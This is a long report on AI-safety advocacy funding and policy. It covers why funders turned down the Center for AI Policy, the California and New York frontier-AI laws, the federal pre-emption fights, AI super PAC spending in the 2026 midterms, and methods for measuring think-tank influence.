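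CAIP's bill also included testing, security rules, liability and emergency powers. So by 2023 the head of AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy and CAIP agreed on much of what the law should contain. Disagreement over policy is unlikely to be the main reason Open Philanthropy later declined to fund CAIP.

After the 2024 election, Muehlhauser wrote a long comment to correct what he saw as misconceptions about the grants. He supported substantial rules for the leading AI companies and said that organisations he had directed money to regularly advocated rules that nearly all of those companies opposed. But most of the money had gone to developing talent and basic knowledge, "rather than work that advocates for specific interventions". He gave much the same reason as in 2020, that he and his colleagues were still unsure how large the various risks were and what would reduce them.

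He also wrote that a refusal was not a judgement of a project's quality, and that most of the guesses he had seen about his reasons were wrong. Sometimes Open Philanthropy was the wrong funder. For example, Good Ventures, which paid for most of its grants, had said that it was not the right source for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, so Muehlhauser sent such projects to other donors. He considered work with conservatives especially urgent because most people in the field were on the left. He said millions of dollars were available for it, but few projects were good enough to fund.

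Critics doubted that the other donors made up the difference. One estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue of his own team, and the critic admitted to knowing less about AI policy than about the other areas. But Muehlhauser conceded that the other donors turned down most of his recommendations, so an advocacy group that Good Ventures ruled out had a much harder time getting funded, even if he liked it.

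In their 2025 statement, Berger and Oehlsen named capacity, visibility (finding out what AI systems can do) and safeguards against the worst outcomes as the three pillars of Open Philanthropy's AI work. Their examples of valuable work on safeguards included proposals to require safety practices of large developers, such as California's SB 53 and the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. They said they had funded only some of the work they listed. They also wanted safety to stay bipartisan and were sceptical of rules that would do little about the worst risks. By then Open Philanthropy had accepted binding rules in principle, but the federal bill it cited was narrower than CAIP's. Green-Lowe had criticised the federal bill for covering only the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction and ignoring the danger of AI systems with goals of their own.

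### Why CAIP lost its funding

In 2024 donors gave CAIP six-figure sums after half an hour on Zoom, but in 2025 its income fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and six other funders and individual donors turned it down, and none gave Green-Lowe a specific criticism. Some said they had better options or no longer thought politics was an effective way to promote AI safety, and others had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding. CAIP laid off most of its staff and stopped most of its work in June. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported the closure in the same week that another advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, launched. The industry was arguing at the time over a proposed federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

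Green-Lowe thought the funders were biased by their own careers. He looked up the grantmaking staff at five of them and found the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and five with political ones. The second figure depends heavily on his weights, because only one person clearly qualified as a political expert. He counted five borderline cases as half an expert each and ten people with a little experience as 15% each. If the borderline cases count in full, the ratio of researchers to political experts falls from 3.8 to 2.2. Researchers were in the majority either way. But a funder that has decided to support research will naturally hire researchers, so the imbalance may be a result of that decision rather than its cause. Open Philanthropy hired a political expert in April 2025, shortly after it had turned CAIP down.

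He also complained that the funders had no written criteria. In an earlier job he had run competitions for homelessness grants in which each applicant could see how many points it had earned and why. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that accurate estimates of cost-effectiveness in AI safety were too difficult, so grantmakers mostly had to use their judgment. That may be true, but relying on judgment without written criteria meant that CAIP could not learn what it was doing wrong.

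Other people suspected that funders with ties to AI companies did not want to slow those companies down. This fits poorly with the fact that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, helped to fund CAIP. One commenter suggested that Politico's articles about the field's donors may have frightened some of them away from Washington, but no funder has said so.

The best argument that CAIP itself was the problem came from a commenter who asked readers to consider why every other funder had said no. Funders often know things they cannot publish, so a group that all the large ones have rejected is probably worse than it looks from outside. Larsen's departure may have been a warning sign. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen, his co-founder, had found political change harder than expected and preferred research and writing. After talking to people who knew the funders, the former staff member also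 came to believe that CAIP's own mistakes had mattered more than they had first seemed to, though none of those people thought CAIP had done net harm. Another reader considered the same evidence overnight and donated $10,000.

However, the eight refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because the funders did not make eight separate investigations. One adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported CAIP earlier, admitted having no inside knowledge of Washington and relying mostly on the opinions of people who did. If several funders asked the same few people in Washington, a couple of bad opinions could have caused the organisation to fail.

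Another adviser to that fund said there had been "more excellent" US policy organisations than it had room for. This suggests a preference for other advocates, and there is some evidence for that. The fund gave money to several lobbying groups, and Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to one, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Most likely, funders had come to accept advocacy but held it to a high standard, which CAIP did not meet because of its staffing troubles and a bill that few in Congress would support. CAIP's closure alone is not enough to judge whether that standard was too high.

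Grant records would help explain the funders' decisions. If total funding for lobbying Congress rose in 2025 while CAIP's share went to other groups, the funders preferred those groups. If the total fell, they were retreating from politics. Congressional staff could say whether they remembered CAIP and found it useful, if someone with no stake in the answer asked them about several groups at once. The three offices that accepted CAIP's edits could privately confirm that they did so.

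The cleanest test of why funders refused the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) would be a second organisation with the same bill, the same openness about extinction and better management. If funders supported it, CAIP's problem was probably its management. If they refused again, the more likely obstacle was the bill or the open talk of extinction. CAIP says on its website that restarting its work would take about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

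## State bills and election spending

CAIP's model bill made no progress in Congress, but other advocates got much further in California. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Within 15 months of the veto, California and New York both had weaker laws on the same subject. The industry then asked Congress to override such laws, and both sides put money into the 2026 elections.

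### California's SB 1047

In California, an outside group that promotes a bill, and often helps write it, is called a sponsor. Senator Scott Wiener's office named three sponsors for SB 1047. The first was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which KQED describes as the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research charity that Open Philanthropy had funded. The second, Encode Justice, began as a group of young activists. The third, Economic Security California Action, saw the bill as a way to hold big technology companies accountable, so the coalition already extended beyond people worried about human extinction.

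The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, the computing threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to assess whether the model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee stressed in its analysis that the bill created no licensing regime. Developers would have made their own judgments, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over bad ones.

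Labour organisations and several technology companies supported the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, while the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and a coalition of industry associations opposed it. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI suggested companies would leave the state and argued that Congress should regulate AI. Wiener called the threat a "tired argument" because the bill applied to any company serving Californians, wherever it was based. Anthropic disliked an early version that let the attorney general sue for negligence before any disaster happened. Wiener narrowed that power in August, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

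The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, according to California Compute, and 48 members of the Assembly voted for it on 28 August. Eight California Democrats in Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His veto message, as quoted by The Hill, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His objection had some merit, since Biden's order had set a much lower threshold for biological models. But he could have asked for wider coverage, and he had also heard months of objections from an industry based largely in his state. The message alone does not show whether the bill's limited coverage or the industry's opposition mattered more to him.

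### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to determine what rules would be workable. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls SB 53 a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047.

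SB 53 requires the most advanced developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share assessments of catastrophic risk with the state and report serious safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law also protects whistleblowers. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and counts later fine-tuning towards it. Most of the duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law creates no new liability for harm, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

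Wiener gave up more on the way to the governor's desk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the late changes:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Some kinds of incident now count only if they actually cause harm.
- Developers no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. They send confidential summaries to the state's emergency services office instead.
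- Cities and counties may not pass their own rules for these models.

A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. The fine alone gives a company little reason to comply, though one that cares about its reputation may comply anyway.

Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. This time Anthropic supported it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following later, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026).

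New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, wrote the bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it, and she signed it in December only after the legislature's leaders had agreed to drop the ban, cut the fines and bring the text close to California's. The act also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

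| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to hold back an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | A share of the training cost | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

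The provisions that survived in both states mostly require disclosure, much as Biden's order did. Unlike the order, these laws passed through legislatures, so a new governor cannot revoke them alone. They also came soon after the public defeat of SB 1047, which supports Green-Lowe's claim that introducing a bill early does little harm. That defeat led to the expert report on which Wiener based a bill that passed.

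Anthropic has since called for stronger rules than either law contains. In July 2026 it wrote that AI was advancing so fast that "transparency alone is insufficient", and that governments should be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe (Anthropic, 2026). That power is stronger than anything in SB 1047, which the company had at first considered too burdensome.

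### The fight over federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the moratorium.

Encode and another lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigned against the moratorium. So did 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, children's groups and musicians worried about AI copies of their voices. Blackburn spoke mainly about children and artists. With so many powerful opponents, the moratorium might well have failed without help from people worried about catastrophe, so they can claim only part of the credit.

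Supporters of pre-emption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

By late 2026 the argument was more about what a national standard should contain than whether Congress should set one. Public First Action, the main political group on the safety side, opposes pre-empting state laws only if no strong federal standard replaces them, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, came from a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan. The morning after the midterms, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a stronger bill in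 early 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models and narrower pre-emption. Trump would still have to sign it.

### Two networks of political action committees

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The first big one for AI, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules in place of state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among its largest donors. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 against the industry's critics and for its supporters in both parties.

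Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First Action in response. Carson also ran Americans for Responsible Innovation. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) with one super PAC for each party and a third for both, and it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

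Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to a US political group that backs AI regulation. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first gift as money to back candidates. Anthropic says both gifts pay for public education and policy work and may not be used to influence elections. The restriction probably matters less than it sounds, because the $40 million lets the group spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

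Totals for the election vary with what the counter includes:

- PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which uses federal filings up to 11 November 2026, puts Leading the Future's network at $36.0 million for and against candidates and Public First's at $26.8 million.
- Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported $48 million from safety groups and individual donors together. One of the groups, the Guardrails Alliance, has the backing of technology workers.
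- Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups, whether or not the groups had spent it.

According to the filings, which are the best guide to what reached voters, the industry's critics had about three quarters as much to spend as its defenders. That gap is much smaller than Green-Lowe's description of a field with 56 advocates would suggest.

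### The Bores primary

More than half of Public First's spending went to one candidate. Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Public First's network spent $15.0 million supporting him and Leading the Future's spent $8.2 million attacking him:

$$\frac{15.0}{26.8} \approx 56\% \qquad \frac{8.2}{36.0} \approx 23\%$$

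Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had shown that it would oppose a candidate who had written a safety law, but the seat went to someone with similar views on AI. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher wanted nothing to do with either side.

The attack also helped Public First, which raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of the primary. Its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began donating because he did not want a rich and ruthless group to frighten politicians into silence. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

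The industry became cautious after the summer. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October. Observers told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres.

### The November 2026 results

Democrats won both the House and the Senate. Leading the Future made its biggest bet in a competitive general-election race on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Its committees spent $4.8 million on Graham according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), or nearly $4.1 million according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

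Public First's network had mixed results. In Colorado it spent $600,000 against Republican congressman Gabe Evans, who lost. In Alabama it spent $960,000 to help Republican Rhett Marques win his primary, but he then lost to the sitting Democrat. A smaller committee that favours regulation, Tomorrow Together, won all six of its races, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #85*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

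In general-election races with a declared winner, 77% of the money for stronger regulation went to the winning side, compared with 69% of the money for lighter regulation. These figures, drawn from the filings, show a more modest success than Hashim's claim that the safety committees had "won big". The 77% figure is based on only $1.1 million of spending, and many of the candidates were certain to win anyway. The Democratic wave explains most of the rest, since Republicans lost close races whichever network had supported them.

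AI mattered to voters, though mostly through data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. In a poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more named corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Voting against a data centre because of electricity bills does not imply support for safety tests for AI models.

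Pro-safety spending may have done more to make lawmakers less afraid of Leading the Future than to elect anyone. Fairshake had been powerful because lawmakers feared it, and Leading the Future tried to create the same fear. By October, Sam Altman of OpenAI was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Lawmakers who vote for AI rules in 2027 will know that supporters of those rules can pay for advertisements too.

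### What the advocates took from earlier work

The lobbyists had earlier policy work to build on. SB 1047 and SB 53 used the same threshold as Biden's order, to which RAND had contributed. Muehlhauser's April 2023 list had included safety testing, information security and incident reports, all of which appear in some form in the California bills. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was one of the leaders of the expert group whose report shaped SB 53. Carnegie is an older foreign-policy think tank that did not get its standing from AI funders.

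Some of the people also came from the earlier institutions. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Thomas Woodside, a former CSET fellow, founded the Secure AI Project. Nathan Calvin, who argued for SB 1047 while at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, later moved to Encode.

Nobody has shown that a placement fellow drafted any of these state bills, and the strategy had mostly overlooked the states. Horizon had no placements in state government, and none of the seven routes into policy that 80,000 Hours ranked in 2023 was in state government. California and New York passed the first American laws on catastrophic AI risk, where Wiener and Bores were already interested in the issue and outside groups were ready to help them.

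Lobbying helped turn useful parts supplied by research into law. Wiener might still have written a bill without the sponsors, since he represents San Francisco and knew many people in the industry. It seems less likely that a bill would have returned within a year of a veto without an organisation dedicated to bringing it back.

### Did advocacy make AI safety partisan?

The voting records so far give only limited support to Asya Bergal's fear of partisanship.

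LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* lists four legislators as sponsors of SB 1047, all Democrats. But FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists at least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, among the 48 Assembly members who voted for it. Some of the bill's most damaging opponents were Democrats, including the governor who vetoed it. SB 53 later passed the California Senate by 29 votes to 8, which looks closer to a party-line vote, but Democrats hold such a large majority in the state that its votes are weak evidence about the country as a whole.

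The Senate's 99 to 1 vote is the strongest evidence from Washington against polarisation. The evidence is imperfect because senators were also defending their states' right to make laws, and some of them would vote against a federal safety law. Public opinion differed little by party in 2025, when a Pew survey found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. A year later, Common Dreams' *Big Tech Has Become the 'Ubiquitous Villain' of the 2026 Midterms* (2026) described both parties attacking data centres and the industry's influence.

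Party leaders have moved apart more than voters have. Political Wire's *Democrats' Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026) quotes the journalist Michael Scherer, who dates the change to Trump's second inauguration, where technology billionaires sat behind the president. He thinks Trump's hostility to attempts to rein in AI has since solidified it. Shaunna Thomas, who runs the Guardrails Alliance, wants Democrats to take up the issue "boldly". Her group would presumably welcome Republican votes, but Bergal was afraid of campaigns that help one party claim the issue as its own.

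Lobbying is probably not the main cause of this split. Experts inside and close to government did more to shape Biden's order than any campaign did, and the order became a partisan target faster than SB 1047 did. The industry's alliance with Trump would have pushed Democrats towards regulation even if the people worried about catastrophe had hired no lobbyists.

Public First has worked hard to avoid the problem. It backed Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee, and apart from the Bores race it put about twice as much money through its Republican committee as through its Democratic one:

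$$18.9 - 15.0 = \$3.9 \text{ million} \qquad \text{against} \qquad \$7.9 \text{ million}$$

Any AI bill will probably need 60 votes in the Senate. Hashim expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes.

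## How think-tank influence can be measured

Think tanks leave no record of their influence comparable to a super PAC's spending reports and election results. Their reports are public, but the officials they hope to influence hear similar advice from many people and seldom explain whose advice they took. Claims about what CSET, RAND or Horizon changed therefore depend heavily on the method used to reach them.

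### Why credit is hard to assign

Several groups usually push for the same policy at once. Before the October 2022 chip rule, CSET's researchers, a national commission and the president's national security adviser had all argued for holding China back. An evaluator can show that each of them took part and still not know whether the government would have issued the rule if any one of them had not.

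Governments also rarely credit their sources. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) found that in Overton, a large database of policy documents, 7.4% of government documents cited another policy document, compared with 38.0% of think-tank documents. Much of what governments publish is routine and needs no references, so the figure doesn't prove that officials hide their sources. But measuring influence only by citations will miss a lot of it.

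Think tanks have good reasons to exaggerate their influence. In *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, the political scientist Donald Abelson reports that the head of a Canadian think tank told him that measuring its impact was "virtually impossible". Directors are much less modest in front of donors, and several in the United States have claimed "enormous influence". Abelson thinks this self-promotion has begun to crowd out their actual work. He cites a colleague who, when asked by an employer to think about the coming decade in foreign policy, half-joked that people at think tanks don't have time to think.

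The most useful advice may also be private. Much of CSET's work reaches officials through private briefings and unpublished translations. A phone call leaves less of a record than a published report, even if the call changes a clause of a rule and nobody reads the report.

### Counting citations, testimony and press mentions

The simplest method is to count how often a think tank appears in public. Rich (2001) did this for 66 think tanks, using congressional testimony and newspapers. Counts are easy to repeat and allow comparisons between organisations. They also show which experts receive public attention. Rich (2004) reports in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* that in the first four months of 2002, four think tanks got 12 mentions in the *Washington Post* on welfare reform, while four universities with well-known welfare scholars got two. He called this a "crude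 indication" of how active the think tanks were.

Abelson separates a think tank's outputs, such as publications and testimony, from outcomes, which are the decisions policymakers make. More activity does not necessarily bring more influence. The number of American think tanks rose from fewer than 70 in 1970 to more than 300 by the end of the century, but Rich found that their influence had not grown in proportion. He argued that many of the newer ones had sought publicity so aggressively, and with such obvious political leanings, that officials trusted experts less.

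Newer studies match documents to their sources on a much larger scale. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) traced citations through about two million American policy documents from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited policy work that drew on scientific research, that work came from think tanks more often than from other government bodies or international organisations. This is decent evidence that governments use think tanks, but a citation may mean only that a politician wanted support for a decision already made. Congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats were in control and right-leaning ones more when Republicans were.

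Testimony is also an imperfect measure of influence. LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks* finds that committees call more think-tank witnesses on the issues that divide the parties most. CSET's many appearances at hearings on China show that Congress trusted it enough to invite it, but not that any member voted differently afterwards.

Kim and colleagues note that influence can also come through lobbying, private briefings, social networks and people changing jobs, none of which appears in their data. The AI funders relied most on those channels. The data also stop in September 2021, before the chip rule, the executive order and most of the fellowships.

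### Tracing text from report to rule

A more detailed method is to check whether a law reuses a think tank's own words. In *Using Ideas As My Maps*, Lerner (2017) compared testimony at congressional hearings with the text of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial regulation law, and then with other major financial laws. He used software to group the hearings and bill sections by topic, then ran an algorithm to find similar passages and compared how often the bills reused different speakers' language.

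Comparing a think tank's proposals with government texts gives evidence much closer to the decision itself than a citation count does, and it can detect unacknowledged borrowing. It will miss ideas that government lawyers have rewritten in their own style. It can also produce a match where the think tank had no influence, because both texts drew on the same earlier source or because the witness already knew what was in the draft. When Jeff Alstott of RAND proposed a computing threshold to the Senate, for instance, he may already have known that President Biden's draft order contained the same number.

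Text tracing works best when researchers have the drafts from before and after a meeting. They could easily use it to check the Center for AI Policy's claim that three congressional offices accepted its edits, if the center were willing to name the offices.

### Asking the people involved

Surveys and interviews can reveal private advice that leaves no written record. For his 2004 book, Rich interviewed 135 people at think tanks and at the policymaking and funding organisations that used or supported their work. He also used surveys in which congressional staff and journalists rated think tanks' influence and credibility.

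The answers measure reputation, which matters to a strategy built on trusted advisers. But people tend to name organisations they have heard of, and an official may not remember where an idea came from or may prefer to take the credit. Rich quotes the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who thought people should be sceptical of insiders' testimony about the power of ideas but not ignore it. That also seems right for Ben Buchanan's recollections of the Biden White House, since he knew what happened there but has a record to defend.

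Rankings by outside experts are even weaker measures. Abelson writes that many people consider the best-known ranking, the University of Pennsylvania's Global Go To Think Tank Index, arbitrary and impressionistic, and that top-ranked think tanks use it to raise money. Clark and Roodman (2013) tried to build a better ranking from citations in the press, new media and academic work, but accepted that influence on policymakers' thinking is inherently hard to measure.

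### Process tracing

Process tracing treats a single decision as a detective treats a crime. The analyst sets out rival explanations and looks for clues that would be likely under one and unlikely under the others. BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing* describes four kinds of test:

- A "straw in the wind" makes an explanation somewhat more or less likely.
- A hoop test is one that the explanation must pass to survive, although passing does not prove it.
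- A smoking-gun test strongly confirms the explanation if it passes, but failing does not rule it out.
- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest.

Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, connects these tests to Bayesian reasoning, which uses probabilities to update a belief as evidence arrives. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose an analyst starts out 30% confident that a think tank shaped a clause. If it did, there is a 30% chance that a dated draft with the same wording will turn up. If it did not, the chance is only 1%. Finding the draft raises the analyst's confidence to

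$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.30}{(0.3 \times 0.30) + (0.7 \times 0.01)} \approx 93\%$$

The same calculation works for the other tests:

| Test | Chance of the clue if the think tank shaped the clause | Chance if it did not | Confidence if the clue turns up | Confidence if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop | 98% | 50% | 46% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 93% | 23% |
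| Doubly decisive | 98% | 1% | 98% | 1% |

If RAND influenced Biden's order, it must have given the White House some advice before the text was final. The claim passes this hoop test, since RAND confirmed that it had made initial recommendations. The claim that CSET's alumni influenced the chip rule passes a similar test, because two of them held relevant White House jobs. Neither case has public smoking-gun evidence, such as a document tracing a particular clause to RAND or to CSET's alumni. The table suggests that this should lower confidence only a little, since most influence would leave no such document.

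The method is good at eliminating explanations. Its main weakness is that analysts have to guess the probabilities and can choose easy hoop tests after seeing the evidence. BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators rarely have doubly decisive evidence. Such evidence may not exist in policy, because a think tank and a president can both have been necessary for the same decision.

### Contribution analysis

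Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed around 2000, tests whether a programme contributed to a result without trying to measure how much. The evaluator writes down every step by which the programme should lead to the result, looks for evidence at each step, considers what else could explain the result, and revises the account where it is weak. If the steps hold up, the evaluator concludes that the programme contributed.

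Rich gives an example in which the steps are unusually easy to see. In the 1970s the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, helped design and establish the Congressional Budget Office, and the Brookings economist Alice Rivlin became the office's first director.

CSET's early steps are well documented. It hired experts, who published research and briefed officials. There is less evidence that the briefings changed officials' decisions, or that those decisions made AI safer. Contribution analysis helps identify such gaps. But even when an account of a think tank's contribution to a rule is convincing, the same rule might have been adopted at the same time without it, so funders can't use the method to determine what difference their money made.

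### Following careers

An obvious way to measure a strategy that funds people is to track where they end up working. Career records are mostly public, and they show what citation counts miss, such as when a researcher stops publishing because the White House has hired them. The records don't show what the person did in the job or who would have had it otherwise.

A baseline helps only if it describes similar people. According to Founders Pledge, fewer than 1% of AI PhD graduates go into government, but that is the wrong comparison for Horizon's alumni, who had all applied to work in policy.

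People also move from government to think tanks. Lerner examined whether think tanks whose staff had worked in government were more prominent in Congress. If they are, the contacts that former officials bring may explain that prominence at least as well as the think tanks' research does.

### What existing evaluations count as success

Founders Pledge's *How we think about charity evaluation* sets counterfactual impact as the standard, meaning the difference between the world with a charity's work and the world without it. Randomised trials can estimate that difference for malaria nets. Founders Pledge had no comparable evidence for the think tanks and fellowships it recommended, so it counted other things.

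The measures used for Horizon were placements, the number of fellows who stayed in policy work, and the opinions of fellows and people in Washington. These are reasonable signs of a well-run programme, but none of them measures changes in policy.

Founders Pledge based its recommendation of CSET mainly on the organisation's strength, especially Jason Matheny's record, and on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. It also had two case studies of influence, both supplied by CSET, and published one. In that case, CSET researchers had taken part in workshops while the Defense Department was drafting its principles for the ethical use of AI, and the supporting documents listed two CSET staff as consultants. Founders Pledge took this as some evidence of reputation and influence, but acknowledged that it had found no in-depth analysis of CSET's role. In process-tracing terms, CSET had passed a hoop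 test, which is consistent with influence but doesn't prove it. The recommendation adds little independent support to Open Philanthropy's judgment because it relied on that judgment, and Matheny, whose record it also relied on, soon left.

The boldest claim about cost comes from Sam Hilton, who had run Britain's All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. Under the forum name weeatquince, Hilton wrote during the argument over the Long-Term Future Fund that the group had won a policy change about every nine months, for about £35,000 each. Such groups are informal gatherings of MPs and peers, and charities or companies often pay for their staff.

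The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. The APPG for Future Generations spent £38,000 in its first 15 months with paid staff. It spent another £63,500 in the next 13, according to Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*. The two reports claim three wins between them:

$$\frac{£38{,}000 + £63{,}500}{3} \approx £34{,}000 \qquad \frac{28 \text{ months}}{3} \approx 9 \text{ months}$$

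The staff had accepted low pay, and the group estimated the true cost of its first period at about £80,000. That estimate raises the cost per win to about £48,000.

The three wins counted as "policy change", none of them a law, were a temporary House of Lords committee on how Britain prepares for extreme risks, a government promise to review its approach to risk assessment, and a promise in the Scottish National Party's manifesto to make public bodies consider the long term.

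The evidence for the group's part in these changes is better than most think tanks offer. On risk assessment, Brian and Hilton could cite an email from Cabinet Office staff promising a review, the public promise four months later, and a letter in which the deputy national security adviser thanked Hilton for contributing. Before writing their paper, they would have put the chance of the change happening anyway below 10%, but they raised it to 33% because the government had agreed so readily. The group's feedback survey is much weaker evidence. Everyone who answered said the group had helped their work, but the percentages fit a sample of only 11 people.

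In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025), Hilton checked what had become of the group's wins, which few organisations do. The government's risk assessments had improved noticeably in ways the group had asked for, such as considering some risks over five years instead of two. Scotland had made minimal progress towards a commissioner for future generations. Hilton cut the group's share of the credit for the Scottish plans from 95% to 45% because other organisations had kept pushing for them since 2021.

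The review separates two measures that are easy to confuse. Attribution is an organisation's share of the outside work behind a change, so the shares add up to 100%. The counterfactual figure is the chance that the change would not have happened without the organisation. If ten organisations each did something indispensable, each can claim a counterfactual figure of 100%, and a funder of all ten that adds up their claims will count the same change ten times.

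Hilton now rates the Lords committee and the risk review together, with a 67% chance that they would not have happened without the group. If they count as one win and the unfinished Scottish plan as none, the price becomes

$$\frac{£101{,}500}{0.67} \approx £151{,}000$$

The revised cost is more than four times the original claim but still low for a better national risk assessment. It came to light only because an evaluator was willing to revise his own figures. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had recommended the group because of an evaluation by Founders Pledge. One page of that research, *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, cites press attention, regular attendance by MPs and peers, and distinguished guests. Hilton complains that policy organisations often present evidence of work like this as evidence of impact.

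### An illustrative price for a rule

The following numbers are invented, apart from the $55 million, which is what Open Philanthropy first granted to CSET. Suppose a grant of that size raised the chance of a good rule from 50% to 60%. The cost of each rule brought about is the grant divided by the increase in probability:

$$\frac{\$55 \text{ million}}{0.60 - 0.50} = \$550 \text{ million}$$

If the chance without the grant had been only 20%, the price would fall by three quarters:

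$$\frac{\$55 \text{ million}}{0.60 - 0.20} = \$137.5 \text{ million}$$

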